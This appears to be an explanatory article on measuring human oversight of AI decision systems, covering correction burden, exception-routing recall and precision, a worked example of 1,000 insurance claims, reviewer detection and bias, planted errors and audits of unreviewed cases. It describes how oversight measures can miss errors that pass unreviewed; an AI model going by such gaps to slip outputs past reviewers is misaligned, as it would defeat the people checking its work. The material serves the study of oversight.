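# Human correction burden and exception-routing accuracy as measures of AI oversight

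## What correction burden and routing accuracy measure

Correction burden and exception-routing accuracy are two measures of how people oversee AI systems that decide cases, such as insurance claims, benefit payments or posts that may break a platform's rules. Correction burden is the time people spend on the AI system's outputs and the number of corrections they make, per case or per 100 cases. An exception is a case that a person should decide or check. Exception-routing accuracy is a loose name for how reliably exceptions reach a person, and the right person.

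Human oversight involves more than correction burden and routing accuracy measure. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. They assess its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Correction burden measures effort and routing accuracy measures which cases go where, so drawing conclusions about harm from either requires further evidence.

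### A decision system with review

In its simplest form, the system works in four steps. The AI proposes a result for a case. A routing rule either lets the result stand or sends the case to a person. That person confirms or corrects the result. Then the result takes effect; for example, an insurer pays a claim or a platform removes a post.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a system of this kind for hospital audits. An AI agent (a language model that uses tools over several steps) searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict and a stated confidence, which serves as the routing signal, the score used to decide whether a case goes to a person. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a clinician reviews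 the case. Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI settles without human review, so a higher threshold means lower coverage and more work for clinicians.

Many systems don't follow this pattern. Doctors who use an AI scribe usually read every note it drafts, so coverage is zero and there is nothing to route. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that can stop mid-task to ask a simulated human a question. Measures for such agents should count questions instead of the cases a hospital would count.

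### Two working labels

Neither name seems to have an agreed standard definition, and research teams use much the same words for different quantities. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, mean by "correction burden" how heavy the work felt. Thirty people corrected AI-generated food records, once by searching a database and editing fields, once by telling the AI what to change. They rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the Raw TLX, at 55.00 for the manual method and 35.83 for the assisted one, a drop of about 35%. The team filed time and clicks under "efficiency" and found 21% less time and 51% fewer clicks. The same people making the same kinds of repair therefore give a saving of a fifth, a third or a half, depending on the measure. (Everyone did the manual method first, so practice may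 account for part of it.)

Chatrath and colleagues use "review burden" to mean the share of cases that go to a person, so it doesn't measure the time spent reviewing them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses a "human intervention rate", the percentage of trials in which a person had to do anything beyond making the initial request. This rate counts approving an action, choosing between two customers with similar names, and correcting a result by hand alike.

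Routing accuracy has no settled definition either. In *Enterprise Process Control Tower for IT-Led Improvement* (2026), exception routing means choosing the right repair route for a business document that has failed to process. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each route and then averages across routes, so a rare route counts as much as a common one. Two organisations' reports of "90% routing accuracy" may therefore not be comparable.

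### The parts of correction burden

Reviewing time is the time a person spends reading an output, looking at the evidence behind it and deciding whether it is right. It includes time spent on outputs that turn out to be right. Correcting time starts once the reviewer has decided to change something. Most published figures combine the two. Liu and colleagues come close to isolating correcting time, because they chose the errors in advance and told participants what the food was and how the cook had prepared it. Participants therefore spent little time looking for errors and mostly made corrections they already knew were needed.

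*Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine* reports how long medical teachers took to check AI-drafted teaching cases. Review and correction together took a mean of 18.72 minutes per teacher for each draft. Three teachers checked each draft independently, so the total staff time was roughly 56 minutes per draft.

The correction rate depends on what one divides by. In *Real-time structuring of the clinical information section for dopamine transporter SPECT reporting*, a small language model filled in part of a brain-scan report for 595 test cases, and 446 of them needed no correction. One can describe the same work by reporting that 25% of cases needed correcting, that there were 34 corrections per 100 cases, or that 6% of all items were wrong. A count also gives every correction equal weight. The medical teachers made,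 per draft, an average of 1.65 corrections to medical indicators or thresholds, 2.43 to faulty logic and 3.12 to terminology and expression. The last group is the largest and presumably the least dangerous.

Measuring the size of corrections is an attempt to fix that. One way is to count changed text, as edit-distance measures do. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors edited 248 AI-written notes, adding a median of 50 words per note and deleting a median of zero. Added words aren't necessarily repairs, though, since a doctor may be recording something the scribe never heard. The other way is to have people grade the change. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* sorts 188 outputs by "revision burden": 3.7% needed no edit, 64.9% needed a minor revision, 27.7% needed a major one, and the nurses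 marked the remaining 3.7% to be withheld or rewritten. The two nurses at first disagreed on 48 of the 188 outputs, about a quarter, which suggests how unclear the boundary between "minor" and "major" is.

Several costs usually stay outside the figure.

- Waiting. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI's note took 15.2% of the length of a consultation, and the AI's own processing took another 6.63%. The study does not count the processing as lost time, because it ran in the background. That is fair if the doctor has something else to do meanwhile.
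- Switching between cases. A timer that starts when a reviewer opens a case and stops when she closes it misses the minutes in which she puts one claimant's history aside and takes up another's.
- Failed corrections. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-benefit payments, assumes that reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, and charges the time for the failures as well. A tally of completed corrections would leave that time out.
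- Later rework. An error that gets past the reviewer comes back as a complaint, an appeal or a repair job, often in another department's budget. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues for this reason that time saved has to be read next to the errors let through, and proposes a "break-even defect cost", in effect the price per escaped error at which the saved time stops being worth having.

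*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks, uses "invisible compensatory labor" to mean the work of clearing up misunderstandings and disrupted workflows that AI systems cause. Most of that work happens outside the review screen, so it does not appear in the screen's log.

### Recall, precision, coverage, destination and time

Routing recall is the share of cases needing human review that the system sent to a person. When recall is low, exceptions go through without that review. Routing precision is the share of cases sent to a person that needed review. Low precision means reviewers spend time on cases the AI could have settled.

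A team that reports only precision or only recall can inflate the figure it reports. For example, sending every case to a person gives a recall of 100%. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent whose task is missing five pieces of information. The agent uncovers four of them but asks 50 questions to do so, which gives a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. The researchers combine the two in F1, a harmonic mean that stays close to the lower value, and the agent scores 14.5%.

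Coverage, the share of cases left to the AI, is easy to report but doesn't measure the quality of the AI's decisions. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 cases of possible fraud, and an exploratory rule, chosen after the agent's failures were known, passed two of them to a human. Coverage was 96.7%, and 39 of the 58 decisions left to the AI (67.2%) were right. The share of cases sent to people can be mistaken for an error rate. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reports 21,452 records sent on for case review and treats that number as demand for reviewers' time, not as an estimate of how many records contain errors.

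Routing a case well includes choosing a person who can settle it. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons an AI may be uncertain when moderating online content. When the evidence is thin, as with an ambiguous video frame, they send the case to a senior reviewer. When the guidelines do not cover the case, they use it to prompt a policy change or retraining of the model, because a reviewer's verdict would settle only that post and leave the gap open. Whether a case reached the right destination is harder to score than recall, because someone has to decide which destination was right. *Enterprise Process Control Tower for IT-Led Improvement* acknowledges that its "correct" routes depend partly on operators' judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a more modest test that any organisation can apply to itself, which is whether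 each flag names the person or role responsible for the decision.

Timeliness is whether the review happens while it can still change the outcome. Recall alone doesn't measure this, because it counts a case as caught even if a person opened it a week too late. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model posts that wait in a queue for review and that people view only for a limited period. A harmful post does damage while it waits, and a review after the last viewer has gone prevents none of it. For each new post, their routing rule compares what the platform would probably lose by relying on the AI with the delay that one more post would add to the queue, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The same borderline post therefore goes to a person when the queue is short and stays with the AI during a surge. They cite Facebook's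 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which comes to four million posts per reviewer per month.

### Three meanings of "needed a person"

Recall and precision both depend on knowing which cases needed a person, and that phrase has at least three meanings.

The simplest criterion for whether a case needed a person is whether the AI was wrong. Bachar and colleagues use this criterion. They train a second model to predict whether the AI's answer is correct, and send the case to a person when the predicted chance is too low. But nobody knows at the moment of routing whether the AI is wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) therefore weighs the labour of asking a person against the harm of a wrong action. If the harm is $R$ times as great, asking is worthwhile whenever the AI's chance of being right is below $1 - 1/R$. If $R$ is 10, the AI should send a person every case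 where it is less than 90% sure, and it may well have been right in most of them. A sensible decision to ask can therefore count against precision afterwards.

Routing a case to a person can also count as correct because the person would have done better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Routing by confidence alone would send such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases on even when it is fairly confident.

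Madras and colleagues express the difference in one term of a formula. Write $s = 1$ if the model passes a case on and $s = 0$ if it answers, and let $\ell_M$ and $\ell_D$ be the losses from the model's answer and from the human decision-maker's. The older approach, learning to reject, minimises the sum over all cases of

$$(1-s)\,\ell_M + s\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for passing. Learning to defer minimises

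$$(1-s)\,\ell_M + s\,\ell_D.$$

The human's actual loss on that case replaces the fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the human is equally good at every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, so the two meanings of "exception" cover different cases. A claim that the AI gets wrong and every available reviewer would also get wrong is an exception in the plain sense but not in the comparative one.

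The remaining meaning is that a rule requires a person. The definition by Gaube and colleagues already includes legal provisions and established criteria among the grounds for intervening. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, the system holds sensitive actions until a human approves them. Here it makes no difference whether the AI was right. A routing system that skips a mandatory review has missed an exception even if the output was perfect. This meaning is also the easiest to check, since the organisation can compare its list of mandatory cases with its log and should find a recall of 100%. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Gaube and colleagues cite, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. That is a duty about the system, and it does not by itself mark out individual cases.)

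### A worked example: 1,000 claims

An insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. The routing rule sends 200 claims to people, including 70 of the 100 the AI got wrong. In this example, a claim "needed a person" if the AI got it wrong.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Left to the AI | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

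Routing recall is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Routing precision is 70 out of 200, or 35%. Coverage is 80%. Overall routing accuracy is the share of all claims that the rule handled correctly. The rule sent on 70 wrong claims and left 770 right ones alone, so its overall accuracy is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that sends no claims to anyone would score 90%. It would handle the 900 right claims correctly but let all 100 wrong claims through.

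This happens because exceptions are rare, so the 900 right claims dominate the total. Sending a right claim to a person lowers accuracy by as much as sending a wrong one raises it, so routing beats doing nothing on this measure only when precision is above 50%. Here the rule sent 130 right claims and 70 wrong ones to a person, and the difference of 60 claims accounts for the drop from 90% to 84%. The routing is still useful, because it found 70 wrong claims, while 200 claims picked at random would have contained about 20. Bachar and colleagues report that the AI models in one of their moderation datasets erred in 10 to 20% of cases, so trusting everything there would score 80 to 90% without catching any errors.

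Precision and recall also depend on which outcome is called "positive". Bachar and colleagues use the term for a trusted, correct output, so their "false positive" is a wrong output that the system let through, which is a missed exception. For the same claims, this definition gives the insurer a precision of 770 out of 800, or 96%, and a recall of 770 out of 900, or 86%.

Suppose reviewers spend 4 minutes reviewing each claim and another 6 minutes correcting each error they catch. Suppose also that they catch 56 of the 70 wrong claims that reach them, correct all 56 successfully, and leave the 130 right claims unchanged. Reviewing takes 800 minutes and correcting takes 336, for a total of 1,136 minutes. The correction burden is about 114 minutes and 5.6 corrections per 100 claims, or about 20 minutes per corrected error.

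The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they catch, which is 56 out of 70, or 80%. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that they change or reject, which is 56 out of 200, or 28%. Review success is the probability that a claim sent to a person ends with the right result. It is 93%, because 130 of the 200 claims were right to begin with and reviewers corrected another 56.

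What remains wrong is the 30 claims that no person saw and the 14 that a reviewer read and let pass, 44 in all. The residual error rate, the share of all cases still wrong after routing and review, is 4.4%. A formula from Chatrath and colleagues gives the same answer. With coverage $c$, success rate $a$ among the cases left to the AI, and review success $a_h$, the reliability of the whole system is

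$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h = 0.80 \times 0.9625 + 0.20 \times 0.93 = 0.956.$$

The insurer's own log would record the 1,000 claims, 200 reviews, 56 corrections and 1,136 minutes, but not the 44 or the 100, so the insurer could not calculate recall or the detection rate from it. There are two usual ways to find them. In a random audit, someone carefully rechecks a random sample of cases, including cases that no person had reviewed. With planted errors, the organisation deliberately inserts wrong outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Without either method, the insurer could not tell whether a fall in minutes and corrections came from a better AI or less attentive reviewers.

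The choice of meaning also matters for the insurer. If company rules require a person to review every claim above a certain sum, and the routing rule sent only 10 of the 40 such claims to a reviewer, recall for mandatory reviews is 25%. The insurer cannot justify the 30 missed reviews by citing the 70% figure.

### Why teams use these figures

These measures take little effort to collect because nobody has to establish the true answer to a case to record how many cases went to a person, how long each file stayed open and how much the person changed. Review software often records this already. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using such records to estimate workload and to find the tasks on which clinicians make the most corrections. Published research has been slower to use these measures. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that draft clinical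 notes from speech, found that measures of editing burden were uncommon.

They also convert directly into staffing needs. The insurer's 1,136 minutes are about 19 hours, or two and a half working days for one person per 1,000 claims. Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that an escalation percentage does not define an operating policy until someone states how many cases humans are expected to handle. Reviewing 20% of claims would take part of one person's job at 1,000 claims a month, but a whole department at a million.

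For someone choosing between AI systems, such figures can matter more than the AI's own accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues compared two models on the hospital audits. Working alone, the first was right in 72.8% of cases and the second in 72.5%. For the whole system to reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with the first model and 29.6% with the second, a difference of 96 audits in every 1,000.

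## What the figures can and cannot reveal in theory

### How different situations produce the same override rate

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate among the outputs that people review, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change. A share $e$ of the reviewed outputs is wrong, and reviewers change a fraction $d$ of it. The remaining $1-e$ is right, and reviewers change a fraction $f$ of that. The override rate $o$ is therefore

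$$o = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

If reviewers correct every error they catch, the outputs still wrong after review are the ones they missed plus the ones they spoiled, a share of $e(1-d) + (1-e)f$. Very different situations give an override rate of 5%:

| AI error rate $e$ | Detection rate $d$ | Right outputs wrongly changed $f$ | Override rate | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
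| 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 0% | none to detect | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the 5% can't tell which row applies. In the last row, the AI makes no mistakes and the reviewers introduce every error. That row is extreme, but reviewers do change correct outputs to wrong ones. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), physicians working with an AI that was right 90% of the time were right only 81% of the time.

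Trends are just as hard to interpret. An override rate could fall from 5% to 3% because the AI improved, reviewers became less attentive, or reviewers stopped making needless changes. A change in routing could also lower it, because $e$ is the error rate among the cases that reach people. In the example of 1,000 insurance claims, the routing rule sent 200 claims to reviewers and 70 of them were wrong, so $e$ was 35%, $d$ was 80% and the override rate was 28%. If the insurer had picked the 200 claims at random, about 20 would have been wrong. The same reviewers would have caught 16 of them, and the override rate would have been 8%.

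Correction burden has a similar problem, because more diligent reviewers cost more. The insurer's reviewers caught 56 of the 70 wrong claims, spent 1,136 minutes and left 44 errors among the 1,000 claims. If they catch all 70, correcting takes 420 minutes instead of 336. The burden rises to 1,220 minutes and the remaining errors fall to 30. If they catch only 35, the burden falls to 1,010 minutes and 65 errors remain. A manager who ranked these teams by lowest burden would put them in exactly the wrong order. (The calculation even flatters the careless team, since it assumes they still spend four minutes reading each claim.)

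### Checking time when the AI improves

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number. In practice people decide how long to check, and they check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo models that choice. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$ (here $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant), where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find. A caught error costs $r$ minutes to repair and an escaped one costs $C$ minutes later on. A sensible checker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected later work. At that point the share of drafts with an escaped error is

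$$\frac{\kappa}{C - r},$$

and the AI's error rate does not appear in it. As long as the AI errs often enough to be worth checking, a better AI makes the work faster and leaves just as many errors in it.

Lijo's example sets $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, $r$ at 10 and $C$ at 600, which gives an escape rate of 0.85%. The table applies the model to a checker who knows the AI's error rate and to one who believes it is a tenth of its true value.

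| AI error rate | Rate the checker believes | Minutes of checking per draft | Errors caught per 100 drafts | Errors escaping per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 9.15 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 1.53 | 8.47 |

Checking time is 11.5 minutes lower in the second and third rows than in the first, and both rows show far fewer corrections. In the second row the AI has improved and quality is unchanged, while in the third the AI is no better and ten times as many errors escape. Lijo calculates that, with repairs included, misplaced trust cuts recorded time by about 12 minutes per draft but adds 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the escaped errors.

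The correction count can suggest that a checker trusts the AI too much, but only if the organisation has worked out how many corrections to expect. Someone who believes the AI errs in 1% of drafts should expect to catch about 0.15 errors per 100 drafts in so short a check, whereas the over-trusting checker catches ten times that.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that the checker cares about later costs, which often fall on somebody else. The constant escape rate also depends on the particular curve for finding errors. Lijo's result about over-trust holds for any such curve, so believing the AI to be better than it is never lengthens the work or lowers the number of escaped errors.

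### Seeing an error and being ready to object

A reviewer can miss an error because she can't see it, or because she notices something odd and lets it pass. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these causes with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on noisy evidence. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is the tendency to report an error given the evidence the person perceives. "Error" here includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though identifying unfair outputs requires someone to first choose a standard of fairness.

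The theory works as follows. Each output gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a cutoff. In the simplest version, the impressions from right outputs and from wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It has the traditional symbol $d'$, which is a different quantity from the detection rate $d$:

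$$d' = z(d) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who is reluctant to object might catch 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly change 2.3% of right ones. If she lowers her cutoff by one standard deviation, she catches 84% and wrongly changes 16%. Her override rate on the insurer's 200 reviewed claims then rises from 19% to 40%, even though her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones hasn't changed.

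A second reviewer might have a sensitivity of only 0.5 but object more readily, catching 28% of wrong outputs and wrongly changing 14% of right ones. On the same 200 claims, he would override 38, or 19%, just as the reluctant reviewer does. She leaves 38 claims wrong because she missed 35 errors and introduced 3. He leaves 68 wrong because he missed 50 and introduced 18, barely improving on the 70 that would be wrong without review. Training or better evidence might help him, while she mostly needs a reason to object more often.

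There is no single correct cutoff. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best one depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the reviewer is, and what each kind of mistake costs. Leaving aside any reward for right decisions, a reviewer should object when the impression is at least

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless change}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

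times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With a sensitivity of 2 and equal costs, the best cutoff catches about three quarters of errors when 35% of outputs are wrong, but only about a tenth when 1% are. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless change, the detection rate at 1% rises to 44%. So a low detection rate isn't proof of carelessness. It may be a sensible response to rare errors, or to costs that the reviewer faces and the organisation doesn't, such as complaints about every claim she delays.

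The AI's answer should move the cutoff too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alerting system does best with two cutoffs for deciding "signal", a lower one when the system has raised an alert and a higher one when it has not. Frequent agreement with a good AI is therefore partly desirable. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that this complicates evaluation, because the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can't show whether the tool's design has shifted the user's cutoff. Two tools could give equal accuracy while one leads people to pay false claims and the other leads them to refuse valid ones.

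Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability $p$, a majority vote catches it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why majority votes were worse than individuals at spotting cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the images showed one. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells in that condition. The insurer could instead let any single objection change the result. Three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would then catch 78% together, but if each wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs, the group would wrongly change 14%.

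### When sending a case to a person pays

How often reviewers catch errors and make needless changes also determines which cases are worth sending to them. *Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, recommends asking a person when the AI's chance $p$ of being right is below $1 - \text{review cost}/\text{error cost}$, which is 90% if a review costs a tenth as much as an error. They prove that this threshold is better than any other when the AI's estimate of $p$ is accurate. A constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount, so an AI that overstates its chances by 10 points will let outputs stand when the true chance is only 80%. Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence among the models they tested.

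The rule assumes an infallible reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the human prefers, so any case that reaches the human is decided correctly by definition. That is reasonable for recommending a film but less so for deciding whether a claim is valid. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) also treat human evaluations as ground truth. They work out which parts of a case to send to a person, such as which of ten aspects of a scientific paper a human reviewer should assess.

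Dropping the assumption changes the threshold. With a review success of $a_h$, asking costs the review plus $(1-a_h)$ times the cost of an error, on average, while letting the output stand costs $(1-p)$ times the cost of an error. Asking is therefore cheaper when

$$p < a_h - \frac{\text{review cost}}{\text{error cost}}.$$

When $a_h = 1$, this is the original rule. With the insurer's review success rate of 93% and the same cost ratio of a tenth, the threshold drops from 90% to 83%. Sending cases between 83% and 90% to people would cost more than it saved.

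A constant $a_h$ suits a reviewer who decides each case from scratch. A reviewer who checks the AI's answer will end up right more often on cases where the AI was right already, so her success on a given case is $p(1-f) + (1-p)d$. Substituting this for $a_h$, and writing $\rho$ for the review cost divided by the error cost, gives

$$p < \frac{d - \rho}{d + f}.$$

The two reviewers both override 19% of claims, but their thresholds differ widely. When $\rho$ is 0.1, the reluctant but able reviewer is worth consulting whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 77%. For the reviewer with poor sensitivity, the threshold is 43%. An organisation that knows only the override rate cannot tell which threshold applies, so it cannot tell whether its coverage is too high or too low.

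### Reliability of the whole system

The reliability formula from Chatrath and colleagues, $R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$, gave 95.6% for the 1,000 claims. The insurer's log gives the coverage $c$, which is 80%, but not the success rate $a$ among the claims left to the AI or the review success $a_h$. At the same coverage, reliability would be 90% if the reviewers caught nothing ($a_h$ = 65%) and 97% if they caught everything ($a_h$ = 100%).

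Reliability can't exceed 97% under this routing rule, because 30 wrong claims never reach a reviewer. The share of the AI's errors that the system removes is routing recall times the detection rate, here $0.70 \times 0.80 = 56\%$, so raising either by a given proportion has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows this in a simulation of food-benefit payments. When people review only the cases that the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if the AI flags 60% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those. The count is also 17 if the two percentages are swapped, and it rises to 21 if either one is 100% and the other is 80%. When staff also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, the count stays between 24 and 27 across the same variations, so the result depends less on what the AI flags.

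One can also solve the formula for the minimum review success the system needs to meet its target, which Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting. Ignoring sampling error, this minimum is $(Y - c\,a)/(1-c)$ for a target $Y$. For the insurer to reach 95%, review success must be at least 90%, which means catching at least 50 of the 70 wrong claims. For 98%, it would have to be 105%, which is impossible, so the insurer can't meet that target by training reviewers and has to change the routing or the AI.

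Chatrath and colleagues warn that review success can change with the routing rule. If the insurer sends people only the 100 most doubtful claims, those may be harder than the original 200, and the 93% may not apply to them. They also warn that where $a_h$ is an assumption, any conclusion about reliability holds only under that assumption, however many cases the organisation has tested the AI on.

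### What planted errors add

Planted errors give an organisation the detection rate. It also needs outputs that it knows to be right, so that it can measure $f$. Otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything gets a perfect score. With both rates in hand, the override equation yields the AI's error rate among reviewed cases:

$$e = \frac{o - f}{d - f}.$$

The insurer's estimated error rate is $0.28 / 0.80$, or 35%, so 70 of the 200 claims were wrong and the reviewers missed 14 of them. A precise estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%.

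The bigger worry is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones. From an override rate of 28%, the insurer would calculate that 62 of the 200 claims were wrong and that reviewers missed 6 of them, when in fact 93 were wrong and reviewers missed 37. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI systems on 100 errors inserted into research papers, names this possible mismatch as its most important limitation. The test spreads the errors evenly across categories, but real papers may contain more of some kinds than others.

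The paper suggests a partial remedy: collect the natural errors that the systems find, sort them by category and scale up each count according to how often the systems missed planted errors of that kind. If the systems catch half of the planted arithmetic errors and find 10 natural ones, there were probably about 20 natural ones in total. But every system missed the same 7 of the 100 planted errors, and this method cannot estimate how many natural errors there are of a kind that the systems never detect.

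Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for rewards and get feedback on some images whose answers are already known. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images and kept it at 20% among the others. When the share was 50% instead of 20%, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images. Reviewers who see many planted errors may also become more alert, and their measured catch rate would then be higher than in ordinary weeks. But the labellers weren't checking an AI's work, and they got feedback, so the effect could be smaller for reviewers who get none. An organisation that wants the extra alertness could keep planting errors permanently.

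Planted errors reveal less about routing, because routing usually relies on the AI's confidence in its own output, and there is no such confidence for an output someone else wrote.

### Auditing cases that no person saw

In the insurer's log, the 30 wrong claims that went straight through look just like the 770 right ones. Nobody opened any of them, so the log has no minutes or corrections for them. If the AI's error rate on those 800 claims had been 1%, there would have been 8 missed errors and recall would have been 90%. At 10%, there would have been 80 missed errors and recall would have been 47%. The log would be the same in both cases. Complaints reveal some of the missed errors, but claimants who were overpaid are unlikely to complain.

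The proper way to estimate $a$ is to audit a random sample of the 800 and use the share found right. A second sample, from the 200 reviewed claims, estimates $a_h$. If the insurer has kept the AI's original answer alongside the reviewer's final one, the second sample also gives $e$, $d$ and $f$, all from real errors. Lijo specifies that audits should be blind and take place after the work is finished. An auditor who knows that a colleague has approved a claim may go easy on it. Auditors also miss errors, so the error rate they find is more likely to be too low than too high.

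Chance matters a great deal in small audits. If a share $q$ of unreviewed claims is wrong, the probability that $k$ audited claims are all right is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

| Audited cases, none wrong | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
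| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The insurer's true error rate among unreviewed claims is 3.75%. An audit of 20 of them would find no errors nearly half the time, while an audit of 300 would almost certainly find at least one. Even a clean audit of 300 would be consistent with an error rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 8,000 errors in 800,000 unreviewed claims. In Lijo's example, where checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.85%, a worker would need 352 error-free audited drafts before giving up checks.

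Estimating recall takes even larger samples. Suppose the insurer audits 300 unreviewed claims from a steady flow like this one and finds 11 wrong, close to the expected number. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.8% to 6.5%. Recall could then be anywhere from 57% to 83%, even if the insurer knew exactly how many wrong claims its routing rule had caught. At four minutes a claim, the audit takes 1,200 minutes, which is more than the total time for ordinary review in a flow of 1,000 claims, and a careful recheck would take longer.

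These calculations treat every audited case as separate evidence. Chatrath and colleagues caution that repeated runs of the AI on one case don't count as separate cases, and that cases from the same customer or site tend to succeed or fail together. An insurer may learn little more from three hundred claims from ten car repair shops than from a few dozen unrelated claims. Chatrath and colleagues also require the organisation to fix the routing rule before it looks at the test results. If the insurer lowers its confidence threshold because an audit came back clean, more claims will go through unreviewed, and the audit won't have covered any of the additional ones.

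## Time studies of correction work

The insurer's total of 1,136 minutes for reviewing and correcting is based on assumed times. Researchers were timing real corrections long before current language models existed, mostly by recording translators as they edited machine translation. The best-known recent trial timed software developers.

### Editing machine translation

Translators call the correction of machine output post-editing. Researchers usually credit Hans Krings with dividing the effort into temporal, technical and cognitive effort. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) defines temporal effort as the total time an editor takes to evaluate and change a text, and technical effort as the number of edits. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding errors and deciding how to fix them. Temporal effort includes the time spent on the other two.

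Cognitive effort is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to infer it from eye movements, pauses between keystrokes or what editors say while thinking aloud. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), automatic comparisons of the text before and after editing correlated best with technical effort, moderately with time, and almost not at all with the length of the pause before the first edit. The editor presumably uses that pause to read the sentence and decide whether anything is wrong, which is much of what an overseer does.

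The most common edit count is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER, which dates from 2006:

$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or replaced} + \text{blocks of words moved}}{\text{words in the corrected text}}$$

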